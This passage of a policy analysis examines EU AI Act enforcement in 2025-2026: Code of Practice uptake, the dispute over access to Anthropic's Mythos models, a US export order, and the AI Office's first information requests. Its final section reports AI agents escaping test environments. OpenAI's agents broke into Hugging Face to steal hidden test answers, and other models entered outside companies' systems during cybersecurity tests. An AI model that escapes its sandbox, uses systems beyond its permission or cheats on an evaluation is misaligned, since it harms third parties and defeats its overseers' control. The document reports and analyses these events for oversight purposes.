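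The study appeared 15 months after the Code and still centred on how to interpret the commitment. Signatories had promised to carry out measures whose meaning was partly unclear. This gives some support to Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty, though refusing to sign would not have clarified for Meta what the Act itself requires.

### What signatories have changed

The public has little evidence of whether signatories follow the Code, because their full reports go to the Office. Outsiders can read what companies choose to release but cannot check it against those reports.

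OpenAI published one of the clearer examples, its Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, about ten months after the first companies signed the Code. OpenAI (2026) says the framework describes how its practices align with the Code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers the four risks the Code requires signatories to assess, as well as incident response, outside expertise and model reports.

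The Code therefore probably shaped the document's contents. It is harder to tell whether the Code changed how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI writes that its older Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applies parts of it to specific legal requirements. The Code does not generally require companies to publish their frameworks, so California's law is more likely the reason this one is public.

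OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) also says the EU's codes build on work the company was already doing, and lists its testing before release, published reports on major models and use of outside testers. It describes the Code as a framework for transparency, safety and security and does not mention copyright, although OpenAI signed the Code's copyright chapter.

This is a company's description of its own conduct, so it is weak evidence of compliance. It is better evidence of why signing was acceptable to OpenAI, since a developer that already tests its models and manages risk through a written framework has less to build. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., July 2025) compared the Code's safety and security measures with what companies across the industry were already doing. It appeared before the Commission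 announced the first signatories, so it can serve as a baseline for later studies but cannot show what signing changed.

A proper study of compliance would need to compare a developer's practices before and after it signed, and ideally compare them with Meta's over the same period. It could measure how long evaluators had with a model, how often outsiders tested it and how quickly the company reported incidents. The Office will hold much of this information for signatories and could publish totals without revealing any company's secrets.

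### Why most of the leading developers signed

High take-up of the Code is weak evidence that developers welcome supranational rules. The Act applied to them unless they stayed out of the EU market, and signing only settled how they would show compliance. Some signed EU codes while criticising them. According to PPC Land, when Google joined the code on AI-generated content in July 2026, it warned that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's competitiveness goals.

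Fear of fines explains why companies prepare for the Act, but not why they choose the Code over another way of complying, since the maximum fine is the same either way. PPC Land reports that Meta's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $225 billion, and a 3% fine would be roughly $6.8 billion. Meta still refused to sign, while Google, whose parent company could face a fine of similar size, signed. A more direct reason to sign is to avoid extra questions from the Commission, which matters only because the Commission has the power to ask them.

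The overlap with existing practice probably explains more. In July 2025, Virkkunen promoted the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). xAI's choice also fits this explanation, since it accepted the safety chapter and rejected the copyright chapter, which restricts how it collects training data. But the overlap is incomplete, because the Code also requires developers to send unredacted reports to a regulator and to report incidents by fixed deadlines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also accepted the copyright chapter.

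The most likely explanation is that developers had to comply with the law somehow, and for most leading ones the Code was a fairly easy way to do so. An oversight body could not count on the same response if its code had no law behind it, or if it had the law but its code was far from what developers were already doing. All the major signatories were still on the list on 9 September 2026, after enforcement had begun and about two weeks after the Office sent its first information requests.

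## The 2026 dispute over access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than most human experts. The company did not put the model on sale. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before other developers had models with similar abilities. The programme initially included about 50 companies, according to The Decoder. Most were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Anthropic did not give access to the AI Office, although the company had signed the Office's Code of Practice in full.

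Outside tests supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the tests did not establish that the model could break into a well-protected one.

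### The Commission's requests

The Commission asked for access for weeks. Anthropic briefed officials on "technical details around the cyber capabilities and risks" of the model but did not let them use it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, which summarises reporting by Politico. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists the two sides had met four or five times by 11 May.

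The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that her talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. Also in May, 30 members of Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model.

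OpenAI took advantage of the situation by offering the Commission access to a new model that could also find security flaws. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer in a letter in early May. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had provided access by mid-May. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes an offer still under discussion, while Schaefer writes that OpenAI was already sharing the model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office, European companies and governments. The offer was voluntary, required little of OpenAI and made Anthropic look worse.

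Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that the visit was planned for Thursday 28 May, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), published on 1 June.

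Anthropic had invited ENISA to access Mythos, but an ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model, although some headlines treated the invitation as access. A source told Pisonero Hernández that the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access" (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). They were also negotiating how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used Mythos, according to Financial Times reporting cited in heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

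### The American export order

By June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 for approved partners and Fable 5 for the general public. They had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

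The government cited national security, concerned that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood that the government had seen a technique for jailbreaking Fable 5. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The company argued that if the government recalled every model on such grounds, no frontier developer could release anything new. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

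*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the April preview after the shutdown. The article describes ENISA as cut off, but the agency had no working access in early June, so the order more likely interrupted its negotiations.

Virkkunen responded on 15 June by calling for cooperation and saying that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The EU raised the ban in Washington the following week. Virkkunen told Bloomberg that she had "also addressed that myself with the Trump administration", according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

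There is little sign that European pressure had much effect. The US Commerce Department first relaxed the order in a letter of 26 June, which Fortune (2026) reported allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 then became available worldwide again.

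American officials credited their own work with Anthropic. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the company had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. After an 18-day dispute, the US government had a promise of early access that the Commission had not obtained in nearly three months of asking.

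### What ENISA and the AI Office obtained

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the agency may use the model only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency had earlier received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

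The American order was in force for only 18 of the 101 days between the report of Anthropic's offer and the confirmation of access, and another 72 days passed after it ended. The US government may have caused some of that later delay, because Techzine reports that Mythos 5 initially stayed limited to approved US organisations after 30 June. But the two sides had not settled the terms of access in June, and the EU had to arrange a secure way of using the model.

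The September announcement did not mention access for the AI Office. The Office had received briefings about Mythos and done its own analysis, but it does not appear to have obtained the model itself by late November 2026.

| Model | ENISA | AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Offer around 1 June, no working access at that time | Briefings, no reported access | Tests before release |
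| Mythos 5 | Testing confirmed on 10 September | No reported access | Worked on testing the safeguards of its public version, Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access as of September | No reported access | No access as of September, according to an insider |
| OpenAI's models | GPT-5.6-Cyber, then GPT-6 Astra | Offer of ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber in May | Tests of GPT-5.5 |

ENISA's access and the access the AI Office might need serve different purposes. A cybersecurity agency wants a model like Mythos to find and fix flaws in European software before attackers exploit them. It needs a working model and permission to test real systems with it. A supervisor wants to know whether the provider has assessed the model's risks properly and whether its safeguards work. It may need access to the model without those safeguards and to the provider's own test results, and it has to be free to reach conclusions the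 provider dislikes.

ENISA got access to Mythos through a voluntary agreement, although The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* credits the agency's tests to Article 55 of the AI Act and presents them as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. Article 55 sets out providers' duties, and the power to evaluate models is in Article 92. ENISA might still find something the AI Office should know, and it already gives technical support to the Office's directorate-general. It is unclear whether the terms of access allow ENISA to share its findings about the model.

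### Why the AI Office had no lever

In the spring the Office could only ask for access, because the Commission could not enforce Anthropic's duties until 2 August. Sioli reminded Parliament of that date at the hearing in May. Until August, she could only hope that Anthropic would keep its commitments under the Code if it released Mythos to the public.

That problem ended in August, but a more lasting one remains. Most of a provider's duties apply only if it places a model on the EU market, and Anthropic said it did not intend Mythos Preview for general release. A company in that position can argue that it has lent its model to a closed group for security work and never placed it on the market, so the Commission has nothing to supervise. The Commission's strongest sanction, ordering a model off the market, is also useless against a company that is already keeping its model off the market.

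Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain took a more optimistic view in an article summarised in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. He argued that the Act covers cyber risks over a model's whole life, including pre-training (the first, large-scale phase of training), so the Office has a legal basis to seek some oversight if the developer plans to release the model in the EU. This argument is convincing for a model intended for customers, since the provider may have to notify the Commission of it before training ends. It is harder to apply if the developer says it will never release the model.

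The Commission could also have argued that Glasswing itself put Mythos on the market. The Act treats a model as made available even if it is free, provided the company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, the programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by July. If any of them were businesses using Mythos in the EU, Anthropic had arguably supplied it there. Anthropic could answer that a restricted test for security purposes is not commercial supply. Both positions are reasonable, and a dispute would probably have ended in court, with a ruling too late to be useful.

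This leaves the Office with the least authority over a model when its developer considers it too dangerous to sell. Such a model can still harm people in Europe if someone steals its weights or if it reaches outside systems during a test, as several models did in incidents that became public that summer. The Act's designers had good reason to exempt research models, since a regulator cannot follow every experiment, but Mythos Preview was a finished model that many outside organisations were already using.

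A developer also loses money by keeping a model off the market, which limits how long the problem lasts. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos. Techzine describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same model with different restrictions. If so, Anthropic placed the model behind Mythos 5 on the EU market when it released Fable 5 there, and the Office can supervise it even though European customers only get the version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic could contest this by showing that it trained the two differently. By August, the Office therefore had a fairly good claim to supervise Mythos 5, but its claim to supervise the April preview was still doubtful.

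### Could the Commission have insisted?

In May, Regnier said that once the Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. In a written reply to Parliament in June, reported by Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory".

Article 92 supports these statements if access is for supervision and the model is on the EU market. The Commission could easily have justified evaluating Mythos 5 to investigate systemic risk, because the Code treats help with large-scale cyberattacks as such a risk and Sioli had already told Parliament that her office had found "significant capabilities" when it analysed Mythos. But Anthropic would normally have had ten working days to respond before any formal decision, so the Commission could hardly have gained access before the second half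 of August.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model in order to supervise its provider. It does not entitle the Commission to use Mythos to search European hospitals or power grids for weak points, or to pass the model to banks, so it would not have given many EU politicians what they were asking for. The EU would still have needed Anthropic's agreement to defend networks with the model. August could settle only the part of the dispute about supervision, although Regnier's promise made it sound as though it would settle all of it.

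The Commission has shown no sign of using the power against Anthropic. Before August, the AI Office had said that it would keep relying on technical dialogues with providers and use formal powers where dialogue was not enough (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*). On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Office was looking for experts to join a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*), which suggests that it was still deciding how to conduct such evaluations.

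The powers may still have helped ENISA. A company that knows the Commission will soon be able to demand access has a reason to negotiate more favourable terms first, and Anthropic concluded the agreement within six weeks of 2 August. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, and OpenAI gave ENISA its models without such a dispute. The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement.

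### Reasons for withholding the model

Anthropic said it limited access to give defenders a head start, because people could misuse a model so good at finding vulnerabilities. Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff who appeared before Parliament on 14 July, said that Glasswing's participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month and that competitors would probably have similar models within months. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may also have wanted only the best outside testers, a lower risk of leaks and less bureaucracy.

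The US government had its own security concerns and, according to Schaefer, opposed any wider access in May. Anthropic may therefore not have been free to agree to the Commission's requests. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

European critics complained about unequal protection and dependence. Large American banks could use Mythos to look for flaws in their systems, while European banks with similarly old software could not. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said the EU could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned that selective distribution creates a bottleneck that weakens Europe's control over its own technology.

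Anthropic's reasons justify keeping the list short better than they justify making it mostly American. Europeans benefited indirectly, since when Amazon or Apple fixes a flaw, it does so for customers everywhere, but that does not help with software that only European companies or governments use. However, the EU was not ready to receive the model securely in early June. Some European officials also thought the debate focused too much on one model. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told Parliament in May that the debate was about all such models and that organisations still had to get basic security right.

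The UK's AI Security Institute had no legal power over Anthropic but got access months before ENISA did. It tested Mythos Preview before release and published its results within six days of the announcement. It later received a newer version. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the simulated company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic also had the institute test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Law attributed the difference in access to reputation, calling the AI Office "an unknown quantity" beside an institute with a proven record. Developers have good reason to work with testers who find real problems quickly. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill, and it apparently did not receive Mythos 5.1 either.

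The Commission is trying to become a more attractive partner for developers as well as a regulator with powers. In its action plan of 7 July, it promises a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity and a blueprint for how European organisations can get access to advanced models (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also plans an EU evaluation capacity, due in 2027, to support the AI Office. These measures would remove some practical reasons for refusing access, but none would oblige a developer to share a model it has not released in Europe.

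They would also not help if Washington repeated its 12 June order. Commission evaluators are nearly all foreign nationals under American law, so Anthropic could not have let them use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while the order was in force. After 2 August, the same order could force a developer to choose between breaking American export law and refusing an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Act's national security exception would not obviously excuse a refusal. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that the exception protects the powers of EU member states and exempts certain military and security uses, and a foreign export order fits neither category. The Commission could fine the developer, but a company based in the United States would probably obey the US government and contest the fine in court.

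## From first duties to first information requests

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Act's duties for model providers had applied for eight months, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Act took effect in stages:

| Date | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force, with no duties yet for model providers | Article 113, 20 days after publication |
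| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties began for new models | Article 113(b), which brings forward the chapter on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over model providers began, including fines | Article 113, general date of application |
| 10 August 2026 | The procedural rules for evaluations and fines took effect | Article 15 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sent its first formal information requests | Article 91 |
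| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |

The one-year gap comes from Article 113, which sets a general start date for the Act and lists the parts that apply sooner. The list includes the chapter with the providers' duties but not the section with the Commission's powers over providers. The article also delays the fines for model providers, although other penalties could apply from August 2025, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explained. For a year, national authorities could therefore fine a company for a banned use of AI, but nobody could fine a provider for breaking the rules on models.

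Providers of older models have longer to comply. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, gives the Commission's timetable, under which the rules become enforceable after one year for new models and after two for existing ones. The extra year makes little difference for frontier models, which developers replace within months, but it matters more for open models, which can stay in other companies' products for years. The provider of an open model released in spring 2025 need not publish a summary of its training data until August 2027. Providers may also dispute whether an updated version of an old model counts as a new one.

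### A year of duties without sanctions

Between August 2025 and August 2026, a provider that released a new model without a training-data summary was breaking the law. The Office could ask for documents and invite the company to a meeting. On the wording of the Act, the Commission could also classify a model as carrying systemic risk, because that power is in the same chapter as the providers' duties. But the Office could not punish a provider that refused to answer, test a model without the provider's consent, or order changes. Christoph describes the Office as limited to informal engagement until 2 August 2026 and able to compel providers after that date.

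The Office spent the year mostly explaining the rules and talking with developers. In July 2025, just before the duties began, the Commission published a template for the training-data summary and guidelines on who counts as a provider. The Office then held what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues", where it discussed with developers how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers also notified the Office of models in the systemic-risk class. The Commission describes the dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and told providers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the talks would continue and perhaps intensify.

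There was a good case for such a year. The Commission endorsed the Code of Practice only one day before the duties began, so providers had almost no time to adapt. The Office was not ready either. Its AI Safety unit had no head until December 2025, and the Commission adopted its procedural rules only in July 2026. A fine imposed before then might well have failed in court. Companies may also speak more freely to officials who cannot yet fine them. From the providers' side, Mätzler remembers the supervision of that period as "very cooperative".

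The case against the one-year delay in enforcement rests on how some providers used it. The training-data summary is the easiest duty for outsiders to check because providers must publish it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had published only sketchy information or none at all by late August 2026. A provider that ignored the duty saved itself work and faced no penalty, while one that complied gave rightsholders material for a complaint. The delay also covered an eventful year for the technology, including the Mythos dispute and the first of the summer's incidents with AI agents.

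A transition period was reasonable, but the Act postponed more than it needed to. The arguments for waiting apply mainly to fines, which need clear standards and careful procedure. They are much weaker for information requests. If Article 91 had applied from August 2025, with fines to follow a year later, the Office could have started a formal record while the companies were still adapting. Some companies would have refused to answer, but the Commission would have known which ones.

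It is unclear whether the Commission can still fine a provider for conduct during that year. The procedural regulation gives it five years from the conduct to act, which would cover that year. But EU law does not normally allow a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct, so a provider would have a strong defence for a breach that ended before 2 August 2026. A missing summary is different because that breach continues until the provider publishes one.

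### The requests of 24 August 2026

According to Mätzler, the Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Virkkunen disclosed them in an interview that Euractiv published two days later. The Commission confirmed them at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The same afternoon, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests.

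The best-supported dates are 24 August for the sending of the requests, 26 August for their first disclosure and 1 September for the Commission's public confirmation. Some secondary reports date the requests to Saturday 29 August, which is too late because Virkkunen had already spoken about them by then.

There were two sets of questions. One concerned safety and security and went to some developers of what Virkkunen called the "most advanced" models. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

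- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions closely follow the Safety and Security chapter of the Code. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

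The other set was about copyright and transparency. According to Euractiv, it went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv uses that figure only for the copyright requests, though some reports give it as the total for both sets. Only 22 companies had signed all or part of the Code, so at least nine of the recipients cannot have signed any of it.

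The Commission has not named any recipient and did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. Euractiv asked both companies, as well as Google, Meta and Mistral, and none replied immediately. Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some for months. Commission spokesman Regnier said they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, which cites Agence Europe.

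Writing first to the companies that had stayed silent fits the Commission's stated policy of using formal powers where dialogue fails. It also lets a developer avoid a formal request by keeping up a conversation, and large developers with staff in Brussels are the most likely to do so. Their informal answers may be just as full, but a misleading one probably carries less risk, because Article 101 ties its fines for false or incomplete information to formal requests. The Office would do better to put its main questions about the most capable models formally, even to a cooperative company, because a wrong answer about those models could matter most.

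The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading given how much the Office asked for. In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. The AI Act does not make this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Euractiv nevertheless reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying. If so, the Office is treating providers more gently than the Act requires. A company that ignores the first letter gains some time but has less to challenge in court, because a letter that can be ignored without penalty is hardly a binding act.

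### Three ways to report a breach

The Office does not have to rely on what providers tell it. By the time its powers began, it had opened three channels for reports from others, which PPC Land compares:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems that only the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the model | No |
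| Downstream channel (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches concerning models or the systems the Office supervises | Yes |

To complain about a model provider, a downstream company must submit a signed form by email. It must explain why it qualifies to complain and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission promises confidentiality, but PPC Land points out that the model provider may get access to the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing a case.

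The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable of the three for frontier models. Only people inside a company can see much of what the Office needs to know, such as whether the company cut short a safety test. If an anonymous source's first report is vague, officials can ask further questions through the tool's secure inbox.

None of the three channels gives authors a formal way to complain that a model's developer lacks a proper copyright policy, even though the Act's copyright duty exists largely for their benefit. The general tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, and the downstream channel is open only to companies that build on a model. An author can still write to the Office, which does pursue such breaches on its own initiative, as the copyright requests of August show. But the author has no right to a say in what follows, whereas if a downstream company's complaint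 leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing them.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published figures on the use of these channels, so outsiders cannot tell whether the August requests drew on complaints. The downstream channel had been open for less than four weeks when the letters went out, and Virkkunen mentions only missing summaries and unanswered questions in her account.

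### Hearings and access to files

The procedural regulation that took effect on 10 August governs what happens if the Commission moves towards a fine. Providers had several months to study the draft, which the Commission published on 12 March 2026. The regulation gives providers the right to be heard in writing, but it does not provide for an oral hearing. Companies in competition cases can request one and argue in front of officials from other departments and national authorities.

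Providers see the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. A company that received a request in August therefore had to answer without knowing what evidence the Office already held. Even the outside advisers who may normally read the unredacted file can be refused a document in exceptional cases, if disclosure would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the defence. These advisers must tell the Commission if they take a job with the provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation.

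The rules also discourage companies from claiming confidentiality too broadly. The Commission can ask a company to justify each claim and supply a redacted version, and if the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as open to disclosure. This is sensible because AI developers regard almost any detail of training as confidential. But the rule protects only the parties to the case, since the regulation gives researchers and the public no access to the file.

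The rules on timing favour the Commission because an information request alone restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine. If a provider ended a breach on 10 August 2026 and received a request about it on 24 August, the Commission would have until 24 August 2031 to fine it. Another request in June 2030 would extend the period to June 2035, and the final limit, excluding any time in court, would be 10 August 2036. A small office that is short of staff can therefore put a case aside for years without losing it, but a fine for a model that left the market a decade earlier would do little for safety.

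The Commission is preparing similar rules for the AI products of large platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft from October under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for fines, again with a limit of ten years.

### The powers still unused

By early December 2026, the Commission was publicly known to have used only one of its formal powers over model providers, the information request. It had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order or binding commitment under Article 93, no interim measures, no proceedings and no fine. In the autumn it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September Regnier reminded providers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Since the Commission does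 not name the companies it writes to, it may have taken other steps without announcing them.

Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, particularly one that began with more than 30 sets of answers to read, but the early months may matter more than later ones. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". SaferAI and others had urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the rules would lose credibility if it never imposed a penalty.

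The Commission also had a political reason for caution. By late July it had announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on large digital platforms. Soares reports that Donald Trump responded by saying Europe was "robbing" American firms and threatening it with "a very big price". There is no evidence that the threat has held back a case against an AI developer. An evaluation would be a less provocative next step than a fine because it imposes no penalty. It would also give the Office its own evidence about a model, whereas so far the Office has mostly had the developers' answers.

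## AI agents that broke out of tests, and whether the Act covers them

The Commission's first formal case against model providers may well concern tests that went wrong inside two American companies. On 16 July 2026 the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attack had come from agents it was running in an internal evaluation. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The Next Web reports that they left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to their test.

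On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In September, outside security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. RubyGems had stopped accepting new accounts for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they did so only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to collect public information. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

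OpenAI had some warning before July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company acknowledged in a technical report on 26 August that it had seen models escaping from their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. The Code of Practice sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, such as an escape that harms nobody.

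### How the Commission found out

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. He called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, telling reporters that both companies had informed them "bilaterally before they become public". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office.

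The officials are probably right about what the Commission knew, and Benifei's complaint fits what Parliament and the public knew. But the published accounts do not give the date of OpenAI's notification. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI could have notified the Office before making its own announcement but after the breach was in the news. Outsiders cannot tell, then, whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

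| Incident | Who made it public | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, September | No formal report as of 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | A notification from OpenAI |
| Claude models and three companies | Anthropic, 30 July | A briefing before publication |
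| A Gemini model and three companies | Google, 18 September | Not publicly known |

Euractiv also reports that OpenAI did not notify the Office of another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. It suggests OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since the company reported only the most serious case known so far.

It is not clear that OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident, although Soares describes the report as required. Euractiv notes that the law does not fully settle how serious an incident must be. Under the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a disruption counts only if it is "serious and irreversible" and affects critical infrastructure. RubyGems closed to new users for four days, which was a disruption but hardly an irreversible one. The Commission could reply that under the Code, which OpenAI signed,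 a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable. OpenAI would probably dispute that its agents had caused one, because it says it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any security flaws.

The provider makes this judgement first, and the Office can correct that judgement only if it learns of the event some other way. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier for companies. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it has published a reporting template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In early September the Commission also warned developers to take the duty seriously.

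### From talks to a possible case

At the end of July the Commission was in talks with both companies, and an official said it would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The information requests of 24 August to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In September a Commission spokesperson answered calls for new safeguards by saying the EU already had "everything in place". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss how to pace the technology.

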